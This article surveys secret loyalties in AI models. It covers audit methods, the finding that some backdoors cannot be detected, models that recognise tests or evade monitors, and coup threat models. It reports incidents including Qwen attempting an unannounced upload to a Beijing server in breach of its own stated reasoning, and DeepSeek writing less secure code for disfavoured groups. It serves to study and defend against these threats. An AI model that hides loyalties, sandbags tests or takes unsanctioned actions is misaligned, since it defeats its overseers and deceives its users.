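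*LoyalLens*, a hackathon project by 2vane, tested whether planting a loyalty in a model makes it care about its principal's interests. 2vane trained small models to favour fictional principals, then gave them decisions in which the principal had more or less at stake. A model that cares about its principal's interests should favour it more when the stakes are higher, whereas one that merely likes its principal might favour it equally every time. 2vane reports that models from two families favoured their principals, but no more strongly when the stakes were higher. The project was short, its result is unreviewed, and it did not test Lamerton and Roger's models. If the result holds up, 2vane's models had acquired something closer to the fondness that Kwon hesitates to call loyalty.

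## What else could reveal a hidden loyalty?

Lamerton and Roger's auditors could only talk to the models they suspected. A company examining its own model can also search the training data, record the activity inside the network and compare the model with earlier versions. Researchers have tested several of these methods, though mostly on models with hidden properties other than loyalties.

### The auditing game

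The best-known test comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then had four teams with different levels of access investigate without knowing what it was. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting high marks from the system that grades a model in training, whether or not the answers are good. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions, but tools that examine a model's internal activity could recover the objective.

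Access to the training data made a large difference, because auditors identified the objective after finding the material that had planted it. In a real case, whether auditors could find such material would depend on who controls the data. An outsider who poisons public web pages can't delete them from the company's copy, so auditors might still find them. A chief executive who ordered the loyalty could have someone remove the evidence before the auditors arrive. The teams' success is therefore a better sign that audits could catch outsiders and junior staff than that they could catch company leaders.

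Searching the data is easier once an auditor knows what behaviour to explain. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some of their models were ending answers with an invented reply from the user. They traced this to a bug that had put user messages where the model's answers should have been, in an average of 11.2 per cent of the training pairs in the affected datasets. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3 per cent to 0.6 per cent. The misplaced messages were easy to see in the data, but poisoned data can look innocent. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that the Phantom Transfer attack, which uses such data, succeeded even against an AI judge that knew exactly how it worked.

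An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has to rely on general filters. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned text. To get 250 documents past the filter, an attacker would have to plant 250,000, which would be only 0.00029 per cent of the data. They conclude that filters must be extraordinarily accurate.

The filter looks more useful for detecting an attempt to poison the data than for keeping the poison out. It would have caught 249,750 planted documents. At Banerjee and Aarne's assumed length of 1,150 tokens, the whole collection would contain about 87 billion documents, so if the filter wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, it would flag 87 million of them. About one flagged document in 350 would be planted. A reviewer who read 3,500 flagged documents would come across about ten planted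 ones, but would still have to recognise them. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known malicious samples to check that a filter still catches them, which would measure recall directly.

### The AuditBench scores

A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because players who know the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. *AuditBench* contains 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and had ten guesses each time.

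| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **Many text openings for the model to continue, without the chat format** | 58.0% |
| **Many conversations in which the model writes the user's messages** | 53.2% |
| **Many answers for which another AI model supplies the first words** | 51.6% |
| **Nothing** | 35.5% |
| **Summaries of audits by Petri** | 30.9% |
| **Internal adjustment meant to make the model honest** | 22.3% |

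The three best tools are all black-box methods in which a second AI model writes a large and varied batch of prompts for the investigator. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat.

The tools for examining the models' internals helped with only some of the models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had learned to hide it by imitating evasive answers. They lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points for models whose training also penalised confessions. The investigator, rather than the tools, was responsible for some of the failures. In one case, a tool picked up features related to the format of programming competitions. This was a good clue, because the model tended to fake solutions to coding tests, but the investigator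 kept asking general questions about puzzles.

The most relevant figure for secret loyalties is probably 22.2 per cent, the average across all tools for the hardest models. These models had learned from demonstrations, and their training penalised confessions. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An attacker can choose the training method and would presumably choose one like this. The model in the 2025 auditing game may have been an easier target, because Sheshadri and colleagues borrowed that study's idea of training on descriptive documents and found models trained that way easier to audit. But a stronger investigator than Haiku, which is a small model, might make better use of the same tools.

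### Linear probes

Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation *h* by a fixed weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Researchers choose the weights and the constant *b* so that examples of one kind, such as dishonest answers, get high scores and other examples get low ones. They often report the result as an AUROC, the probability that a random example of the first kind scores higher than a random one of the others, which would be 50 per cent if the scores were assigned at random.

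MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a probe on Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents. 2vane gives its AUROC as 99.3 per cent. The probe detected when a model was about to misbehave, which happens only when the trigger is present. It could therefore raise an alarm during use, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't rely on it before release. The sleeper agents also switched between two sharply different modes, whereas a model that slightly shades its advice in somebody's favour may have no such switch to detect. Lamerton and Roger add that nobody has settled whether the result holds for models trained to deceive the people examining them.

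A probe can also pick up on the wrong feature of its training examples. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests deception probes on answers in eight unusual styles, including pirate talk and Shakespearean English, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. To find out whether the probes' fragility is fundamental, the researchers trained some on four of the styles and tested them on the other four. They also compared probes with a simple classifier that used only the words in the answers, to check whether looking inside the model improved detection.

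Of the probes here, only 2vane's targets loyalty to a named principal. 2vane compared a loyal model with a control trained on the same data except for about 120 tokens of the answers. The probe separated the two models perfectly, even on prompts unrelated to the principal, and 2vane reports the same result in a second model family.

The probe's perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. Telling two known models apart is easier than recognising loyalty in a third, and an auditor with one suspicious model doesn't have a matched neutral model to compare it with. The probe also failed to transfer from one principal to another. A more convincing test would use several models loyal to the same principal and several neutral ones, and check whether the probe could classify models left out of its training.

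Defenders could build those models themselves. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests that they copy the attacker's likely procedure and study the traces it leaves. They would have to guess at the procedure, and since 2vane's probe works for only one principal at a time, they might have to repeat the work for every principal on their list.

### Looking for special authority

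A loyal model has to treat its principal differently from other people, and that difference might be detectable in its internal workings. Kwon suggests comparing how the model reasons about helping a particular person with how it reasons about harming him, and checking whether the difference is larger than the normal variation in its attitudes to people. An auditor could also find the internal pattern that appears when the model defers to a legitimate authority, then check whether the same pattern appears when it reads about a private individual.

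Unequal treatment is hard to interpret because models have good reasons to treat people differently. A president can give orders that a shopkeeper can't, and the model will have read far more about the president. It would be useful to compare how a model treats people in similar positions, such as holders of the same office or heads of similar companies. If it treats one chief executive's wishes as commands but those of competing executives as opinions, knowledge of the world doesn't explain the difference.

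Sparse autoencoders, one tool for this kind of search, break a model's activations into features that people can often label, such as "criticism of government". Using ordinary chat, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator found one model's hidden dislike of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8. With an activation oracle, an AI model that describes another model's activations in words, it succeeded in 14. The better black-box tools did at least as well, with 15 successes.

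Fine-tuning can leave activation oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines this problem using models that each hide a different word, such as "moon" or "leaf". Linear probes could still tell the models apart, so the information was there. An insider who could alter both a model and the oracle that examines it might exploit such a blind spot.

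Kwon also hopes to detect a model that considers helping its principal and decides against it. The rejected action might still show up as an unusually high probability for words the model did not choose. This could work for a broad loyalty, which requires judgement, but is less promising for a narrow one that works more like a reflex. A model waiting for a password may have nothing to consider until the password arrives.

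### Comparing the model with a trusted original

A cryptographic fingerprint can prove that a company is running the model it approved, but not that the approved model was sound. Fingerprints also work badly during training, because every training step changes the weights, leaving no fixed version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne propose making training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun part of it and check that it produces the same weights. They say this needs more research.

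Another option is to save the model at every training step, but this takes a lot of storage. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each and trains for 100,000 steps. Each copy would take up 2 terabytes, and all of them together would take up 200,000 terabytes, not counting the training data and other records an auditor would want. A company could save fewer copies, but it would then be harder to tell exactly when something changed.

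An auditor who has an original and a later version of a model can study how they differ. Minder and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than an agent that could only question the model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may be easier with models trained for one narrow purpose. A company's normal post-training deliberately changes thousands of things, and a planted loyalty would be one more change among them.

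All of these comparisons require an original that somebody has good reason to trust. If the pretraining data was poisoned, even the earliest complete version is compromised. If a model with a hidden loyalty helped build its successor, there may be no clean version anywhere in the model family.

### Scanning for unknown triggers

Some tools try to find a backdoor's trigger without any hint of what it is. Neural Cleanse, which Kwon uses as his main example, does this for models that sort inputs into categories, such as types of road sign. For each category, it looks for the smallest change that would make the model put inputs from the other categories there. Normally the change has to be fairly large, but a trigger lets a smaller one work. If one category needs a much smaller change than the rest, the tool reports that category as suspicious.

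This avoids trying triggers one by one, which would be hopeless if the trigger is a good password. A random 12-character password made of upper- and lowercase letters and digits has 62¹², or about 3 × 10²¹, possible values.

A language model, however, has no short list of categories to check. Researchers have also built classifier backdoors whose trigger changes from one input to the next, to avoid this kind of scan. Kwon's main objection is that a broad loyalty may have no fixed trigger. Scanners are therefore best suited to loyalties triggered by a password, where there is a fixed trigger to find. Even after finding the password, the auditor would still not know what the model does when it reads it or whose interests it serves.

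### The cost of testing by name

A hidden loyalty is easier to audit for than other hidden behaviours in one respect, because only a limited number of people are plausible principals. Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, including senior officials and the heads of AI companies. Adding every insider with access to training brings the list to between 500 and 2,000 people.

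An auditor could test each candidate principal in a range of situations. With *P* principals, *S* situations and *n* trials of each pair, the auditor would run *P* × *S* × *n* trials. The table assumes 100 situations. Twenty trials per pair matches the number of Petri audits that Lamerton and Roger ran for each model at each level of knowledge.

| Principals | Trials at 20 per pair | Trials at 59 per pair |
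|---|---|---|
| **25** | 50,000 | 147,500 |
| **500** | 1 million | 2.95 million |
| **2,000** | 4 million | 11.8 million |

The last column is there because 20 trials may be too few. If the loyalty appears in only 5 per cent of trials even when the auditor has the right person and situation, an auditor who runs 20 trials has a 36 per cent chance of missing it (0.95²⁰). It takes 59 trials to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

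A leading AI company could afford even the larger searches. At an assumed $1 per conversation, the basic search would cost $50,000 for the short list and $4 million for the longest. False alarms would be a bigger problem. If 1 per cent of innocent pairs looked suspicious, the short list would produce about 25 false leads and the longest about 2,000. Investigating them would require comparisons with untrained models and other principals, which the Qwen audits showed were necessary.

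The weakest assumption is that 100 situations are enough. Kwon observes that checking a suspected trigger takes one input, whereas checking for loyalty to one person takes a set of tests in different contexts. No list of tests is sure to include the one situation that activates a narrow loyalty, and running more trials of the wrong situations won't help. If the loyalty needs two of the 100 situations at once, there are 4,950 pairs to try, and the short list alone takes nearly 2.5 million trials. Listing the principals helps, but it makes only half of the search manageable.

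### Impersonating the principal

An auditor might avoid searching through situations by pretending to be the principal. A loyal model that takes orders needs some way to recognise the person giving them. If the auditor can convince the model that he is that person, it may reveal its loyalty by obeying a request it would refuse from anyone else. Without the 100 situations, running 20 trials per candidate would take 500 trials for the short list and 40,000 for the longest.

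*AuditBench* tests something fairly close to this idea. Some of its models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this through ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. When it had the models write the user's side of conversations, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then posed as people from different AI companies, compared the answers, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts with one model and 14 of 16 with another.

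Those models accepted anyone's claim to work at Anthropic. An attacker could train his model to ignore such claims and require a password or a fact that only the principal would know. Auditors might respond by changing the model's beliefs, for example by fine-tuning a copy on documents in which the principal now uses a certain account. It is unclear whether this would fool a capable model. Impersonation would also reveal little about a model that favours its principal without any contact from him.

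An obedient answer doesn't prove loyalty either. Models often go along with whatever the user says, and might give more latitude to someone who claims to be a president than to someone who claims to be a plumber. The auditor would have to impersonate several people of similar rank and look for one who gets special treatment.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors. Their definition of "undetectable" comes from cryptography. Imagine that a tester receives a model that came either from honest training or from training with a backdoor, and has to say which. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *T*,

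|Pr[*T* accepts the honest model] − Pr[*T* accepts the backdoored model]| ≤ ε(*n*),

where ε(*n*) shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of *n*. The number *n* sets the strength of the cryptography, much as the length of a key does. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A tester with unlimited time might still succeed.

The paper has two main results. The first concerns testers who can only give a model inputs and look at its outputs. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist,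 which most cryptographers believe.

The second result covers testers who can also see all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple models whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers think is very hard.

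Neither result settles what auditors can do with language models. People who can only ask the model questions can't detect the signature check, but someone who inspected the model's internals might notice the extra components. The second proof doesn't cover large language models, which have many layers and learn from enormous amounts of text. In both cases the attacker also controls the training procedure, which gives them far more influence over the model than someone who plants web pages has.

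The first result applies poorly to a broad loyalty. The signature backdoor stays hidden because only the attacker can produce an input that activates it. A model that acts whenever it sees an opportunity for its principal must respond to ordinary situations, and an auditor can create some of those. The theorem is much more worrying for the password case, where the attacker needs only a message that nobody else can write. It is a good reason not to treat a clean black-box audit, however long, as proof that a model is safe.

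### When a model recognises the test

Even a well-chosen test may fail if the model realises it is being tested. Suppose a loyalty appears in 70 per cent of the right situations, but the model recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves well in them. The loyalty will then appear in 7 per cent of trials, and 20 trials have about a 77 per cent chance of catching it. If the model recognises 99 per cent of tests, the chance falls to about 13 per cent. These figures assume that the model's guesses are independent from one trial to the next. If something about the setup reveals that it is a test, all 20 trials may fail for the same reason.

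The 2026 experiments with planted loyalties provide little direct evidence about test awareness. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning, not to notice evaluations. Apollo Research found that standard evaluations could not distinguish deliberately misaligned models from ordinary ones. Test awareness could explain that result, but so could weak tests. White-box access, which lets testers examine and change a model's internal activity, might help. Hua and colleagues (2025) took a model that behaves differently when it thinks it is being evaluated and adjusted its internal activity so that it acted as if it were in real use.

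Developers also hope to catch disloyal models by reading the reasoning they write out before they act. Kwon imagines a monitor that looks for thoughts such as "this would help X but is too risky". This works only if the model writes such thoughts down, and some results from 2026 are discouraging. When Lamerton and Roger supplied the opening words of what looked like a model's private notes, the continuation never revealed the loyalty at any of the first four levels of auditor knowledge, though those models may not have had a plan that their notes could reveal.

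The models that hid a word are a clearer example of how a model's text can fail to reveal a secret. Probes could tell these models apart even when they had all written the same text, so a monitor that read only the text would have missed the difference. But a single word is far simpler than a plan, so this doesn't show that a model could plot a coup without writing any of it down. Long, difficult tasks may require written reasoning, at least for now.

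The monitor may also be compromised. Bowers and colleagues (2026) found that 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier meant to block harmful requests, and that this harmed its normal performance too little to be noticed in testing. If the same company trains both the model and the monitor, an insider who can tamper with one may be able to reach the other.

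## Has anything like this been seen in deployed systems?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that anyone deliberately trained a secret loyalty into a deployed frontier model. But several deployed models have favoured a particular person or government, and users or outside researchers usually noticed before the developer said anything. Outsiders can measure favouritism by asking questions and comparing the answers, but they usually can't tell why a model favours someone or whether anyone meant to hide it.

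### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and within days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, a post on his weblog, describes asking it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, with a one-word answer. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, and its displayed reasoning noted that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". It answered "Israel".

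*Grok searches for Elon Musk’s opinion before answering tough questions* reports that when the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok about the same conflict, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer were about Musk. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports the same pattern in Grok's answers on abortion and US immigration.

These were scattered trials by curious users, so they don't establish how often Grok did this. Willison wrote that it happened "sometimes", and he mentions a user whose Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". His wording fits the evidence better than the abstract of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, which describes a model that "systematically" consulted one person's views before answering some political questions.

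The wording of the question also mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran five searches and produced a long answer with a table of arguments for both sides. The system prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy and didn't mention Musk.

xAI gave its explanation on 15 July. Asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but it knew that xAI had built it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) also found a separate change, which told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity or preferences.

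The explanation is plausible. Willison had guessed much the same four days earlier, and the difference between his two questions is consistent with it. Still, outsiders can't examine Grok's training data, so they can't rule out that something in it encouraged the behavior. The repair may also have left the tendency in the weights, so it could reappear if someone ran the model without that line.

Grok looked up Musk's views, but the trials don't show it considering what would help him, and it searched openly. At most, this is the mildest form of loyalty, in which a model trusts what its principal says too readily.

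### Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

In two earlier incidents, according to xAI, people changed Grok's system prompt without permission. In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok 3 to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out.

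In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person, but it promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot around the clock.

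The February line comes closer to a secret loyalty than anything else on record. It protected Musk and Trump, an employee wrote it deliberately, and xAI had not told users about it. It might even meet Kwon and colleagues' definition if the employee wanted to serve either man, though Babuschkin's account suggests a clumsy attempt to improve the product. It would fail Banerjee's stricter test, which requires a loyalty to be hard to uncover. The May change has no clear beneficiary. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, but that is weak evidence that anyone changed the prompt for his sake.

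Both incidents are useful evidence of what insiders can do. The employees convicted in the Twitter and Google cases took information out of their companies. At xAI, according to the company, an employee changed what a widely used chatbot told the public, and nobody stopped the change before it took effect. But the employee edited the system prompt, not the model itself.

### Chinese models and the party line

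Researchers have measured political favouritism most thoroughly in Chinese models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek echoed four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The ratio sounds dramatic partly because the underlying rates are low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one DeepSeek model, V3.1, matched misleading party talking points in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones.

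CAISI is not neutral. A White House plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its announcement quoted the commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make its counts wrong, but the test counted only Communist Party narratives, so it can't show whether American models repeat their own government's narratives.

In December, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. CAISI found little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. These scores can't be compared with the September ones because CAISI had expanded its set of questions. Both sets of scores describe models from 2025, and CAISI's 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost, not party narratives.

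The text that models learn from explains part of this pattern. Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that traced phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media into training data and then into the output of commercial models. The researchers asked models political questions about China in Chinese and English, and human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government more than 75 per cent of the time. Across 37 countries, models also portrayed governments with stronger control of the media more favourably in the national language than in English. The researchers acknowledge that this second result is only a correlation.

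On this account, a model can favour a government even if its developer never intended it to. The government coordinated the newspapers deliberately, but perhaps only to influence their readers. That aim may change because, according to the study, language models give powerful actors a new reason to spread text online.

China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to 52 per cent of sensitive questions asked in Chinese, while R1, built from the same base model, did so for only 30 per cent. A later version of R1 gave more template answers, which read like statements from party representatives. Since the models share a base, pretraining text can't fully explain how they answer these questions, and DeepSeek probably changed something in post-training.

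Even so, this looks more like domestic censorship than covert loyalty. Chinese law openly requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so the general aim is public, even if the methods are not. A model secretly trying to win over foreigners would presumably try hardest in foreign languages, but Kimi was least compliant in those languages. The simpler explanation is that Chinese text and Chinese rules have their greatest effect in Chinese, though a very cautious agent might hold back in English because American testers would be watching.

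### DeepSeek's code

A slant in code is harder for users to notice than a slant in political answers. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers at the security company CrowdStrike gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and told it whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They tried 121 versions of this description, including one with no details, and ran every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 answers. The description was always irrelevant to the task. An AI judge scored the security of the code and was 91 per cent accurate on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

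R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when given no details about the customer, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but the relative increase is 43 per cent, or 8.2 percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

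DeepSeek's R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan in its reasoning. The researchers ran the downloaded weights themselves, so a filter in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the refusals.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If it comes from a single description, it is based on 250 answers, and the baseline presumably is too. The 95 per cent interval for the increase would then run from about 1 to 16 percentage points. With 120 descriptions compared against the baseline, chance alone would produce about two increases this large. The wider pattern is more convincing, because anyone familiar with Chinese politics would have predicted the groups CrowdStrike names. In a follow-up, R1 repeatedly built a website for a Uyghur group, and every version had severe security flaws. In one version, anyone could open the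 administrator's page. A football fan club's website had much milder flaws.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, which made its code worse. That would be roughly the reverse of the experiment in which models trained on insecure code began to endorse violence. Alternatively, any ominous description of the customer might lower the quality of the code. The Islamic State was on the list of customers and would make a good comparison, but CrowdStrike's article gives no result for it.

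The Tibet example is a reason to doubt that R1 was serving Beijing. China governs Tibet, so a model loyal to the Chinese government should write secure code for industrial control systems there. A crude association with the word "Tibet" explains the flaws better than a goal does. CrowdStrike's article includes no explanation from DeepSeek and mentions no fix. DeepSeek could correct later models, but it can't change copies of R1 that people have already downloaded.

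### Planted text in public code

An outsider may also have tampered with DeepSeek's R1. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and that users could then bypass the model's safeguards. They present this as proof that attacks on the integrity of AI systems are already happening.

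Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the person who claims responsibility for the attack is also a main witness to it. To confirm the claim, someone would have to show that the text was in DeepSeek's training data and that it caused the behaviour. A model connected to the internet might instead read the planted text while answering. Some text that defeats safeguards also works on models that have never seen it. Running the downloaded weights offline and comparing them with a model trained before the text appeared would help to rule out both explanations.

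If the account is right, an individual with no access to a company can affect a deployed model through public data. The change still wouldn't be a secret loyalty, because it served no principal.

### A Qwen model and a server in Beijing

The most discussed case of 2026 began on 23 October, when the Canadian AI company Cohere was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and asked it for a rule to detect malicious file downloads. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, but then inventoried the machine it was running on and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing. The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

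Cohere says this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but that a service handling 10 million actions a week could see up to 100 attempts, according to The Standard's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. Such an event would be easy to miss in ordinary testing. If each action independently had a one in 100,000 chance of producing an attempt, a tester who watched 10,000 actions would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no attempts.

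Cohere said the behaviour could be a deliberate mechanism for contacting Alibaba's servers or a harmless remnant of training, and that nobody outside Alibaba could tell which. Most outside researchers favoured the second explanation. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* explains their reasoning: Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if those tasks routinely saved files to the company's servers, the model would have learned to do the same.

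Critics also objected to Cohere's follow-up test, which gave the model the start of a network command to finish. The model sometimes filled in Alibaba addresses, but a model trained on many such commands may do that without any intent to contact Alibaba. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such prompting, and it published the raw records. UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* reports that one sceptic who read them agreed that Qwen could invent suspicious addresses but found no proof of a backdoor or intentional concealment.

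Cohere has a commercial interest, since it sells models to governments that might otherwise use free Chinese ones, but its evidence is public and it did not claim to know the cause. The training explanation seems more likely, mainly because the model tried to send placeholder text, which would be useless to a spy. However, a deliberate mechanism might test its connection before sending anything valuable. Outsiders could check whether the model makes more attempts when the machine holds valuable files, and Alibaba could say whether it had used that storage bucket in training. Alibaba had not commented when the first reports appeared.

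### What outsiders can and cannot establish

The table compares the cases with the four parts of the definition.

| Case | Specific principal | Interests advanced | Intention | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4's searches, July 2025** | Musk | Slightly, by echoing his views | xAI says none | Not announced, but visible in the displayed reasoning |
| **Grok 3's prompt, February 2025** | Musk and Trump | Yes, by ignoring some criticism | Someone wrote the line on purpose, but for unclear reasons | Not announced, but users found it |
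| **Grok's prompt, May 2025** | None clear | Unclear | Someone made the change on purpose, but for unknown reasons | Not announced, but obvious in the replies |
| **Chinese models' political answers** | Chinese government and Communist Party | Yes, mostly in Chinese | Partly, since the law requires it | The law is public, but the training is not |
| **DeepSeek-R1's insecure code** | Possibly the Chinese government | Doubtful | Unlikely, according to CrowdStrike | Not announced |
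| **DeepSeek-R1 and the planted text** | None | No | Yes, by an outsider, if the account is right | The person responsible described it publicly |
| **Qwen's attempted upload** | Possibly Alibaba or the Chinese government | No, since the upload failed | Unknown | Not announced, and at odds with the model's written reasoning |

Outsiders supplied most of the evidence in the first two columns, and they could have done so without the developer's help. For evidence of intention, they depend on the developer. The public's knowledge of the motives behind Grok's prompts comes from xAI, and only Alibaba can examine how it trained Qwen.

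Concealment is also hard to judge from outside. A developer that says nothing about a bias may be hiding it or may not have noticed it. Qwen used tools after promising not to, which looks like deception, but a model whose actions do not reliably follow its reasoning would do the same.

The list is also biased towards cases that were easy to detect. Grok displayed its searches, and Qwen tried to contact a server from inside a monitored test. A loyalty that was activated only by a password would probably not be on the list, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exists.

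Developers could make favouritism easier to judge by testing for it and publishing the results. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 says the company did not believe the model was acting on any goal that Anthropic couldn't readily observe. That is a useful finding about hidden plans, but it doesn't measure how the model treats Anthropic or its leaders. A model could judge its maker too kindly in every conversation without having any plan. A developer could measure this by giving the model the same complaint about the developer's chief executive and about a competitor's, and reporting how much the responses differ.

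## Is a hidden loyalty more dangerous than open misuse?

Someone could use AI to seize power without hiding a loyalty in a model. A head of state could demand robots that openly obey him, or a company's leaders could give orders to a powerful system that only they can use. Power could also gradually concentrate among a few people without anyone plotting a coup. Secret loyalties matter most if they would succeed where these other routes fail.

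### Why the hidden route looks worse

A secret loyalty can serve someone with no official authority. To obtain a singular loyalty, a person needs a position from which to demand it, such as the presidency or command of an army. An engineer or a foreign intelligence service has no such position, and neither does the head of an AI company when the machines belong to the army.

People who might resist open control also know that it is happening. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will prioritize his directives, with only minimal checks on whether these are legal. The media protest and officials resign, but he continues and the courts let him. His opponents know what they are fighting from the first day, and they might have won if the judges had been firmer. If the same systems had been secretly loyal to him, officials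 would have had no reason to resign and his opponents would have had nothing to challenge in court.

Many safeguards against misuse would miss a secret loyalty. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, then check whether they do. But a secretly loyal model could refuse to help an evaluator, or anyone else who asked, plan a coup while still being willing to help its principal.

An opposition party, a court or an allied army would reject an openly partisan model but could adopt one that seems neutral. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that leading models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support military targeting. Nobody has shown that any of these models is disloyal, but a loyalty hidden in one of them would already have a very wide reach.

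A hidden loyalty might not need to reach the whole army. In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who led the Forethought report on coups, argued that 10 per cent of the AI systems being secretly loyal could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. That is a demanding condition, but a cautious designer might well tell military robots to do nothing when the law is unclear. This rule would stop robots without the secret loyalty from joining a coup, but it would also stop them from preventing one.

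Finally, a hidden loyalty in a popular model can stay dormant for years, so the person it serves can decide later whether to use it and might even regard it as insurance. A president who openly controls the army, by contrast, has opponents who will try to take that control away.

### Why open control may be easier

Waiting also gives investigators more time. Davidson imagines a company that trains a secretly loyal model and goes undetected for five years, until someone invents a better test and runs it on the stored weights. To be safe, the plotters would have to lock those weights away, deal with the records of the training data, and guess which tests their own staff and customers might try. Davidson suspects that a company leader considering the plan would conclude, for most of the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, that he might get caught. Exposure could ruin him even if the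 model had never acted on its loyalty.

A head of state can avoid this problem by claiming that the loyalty is proper, since he is the commander-in-chief and weapons have never before checked whether an order is legal. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control over the armed forces, but its framers did not foresee robot soldiers, and he is not confident that its wording would rule out a robot army loyal to the president. The plan is also obvious enough that the president would not need a brilliant AI strategist.

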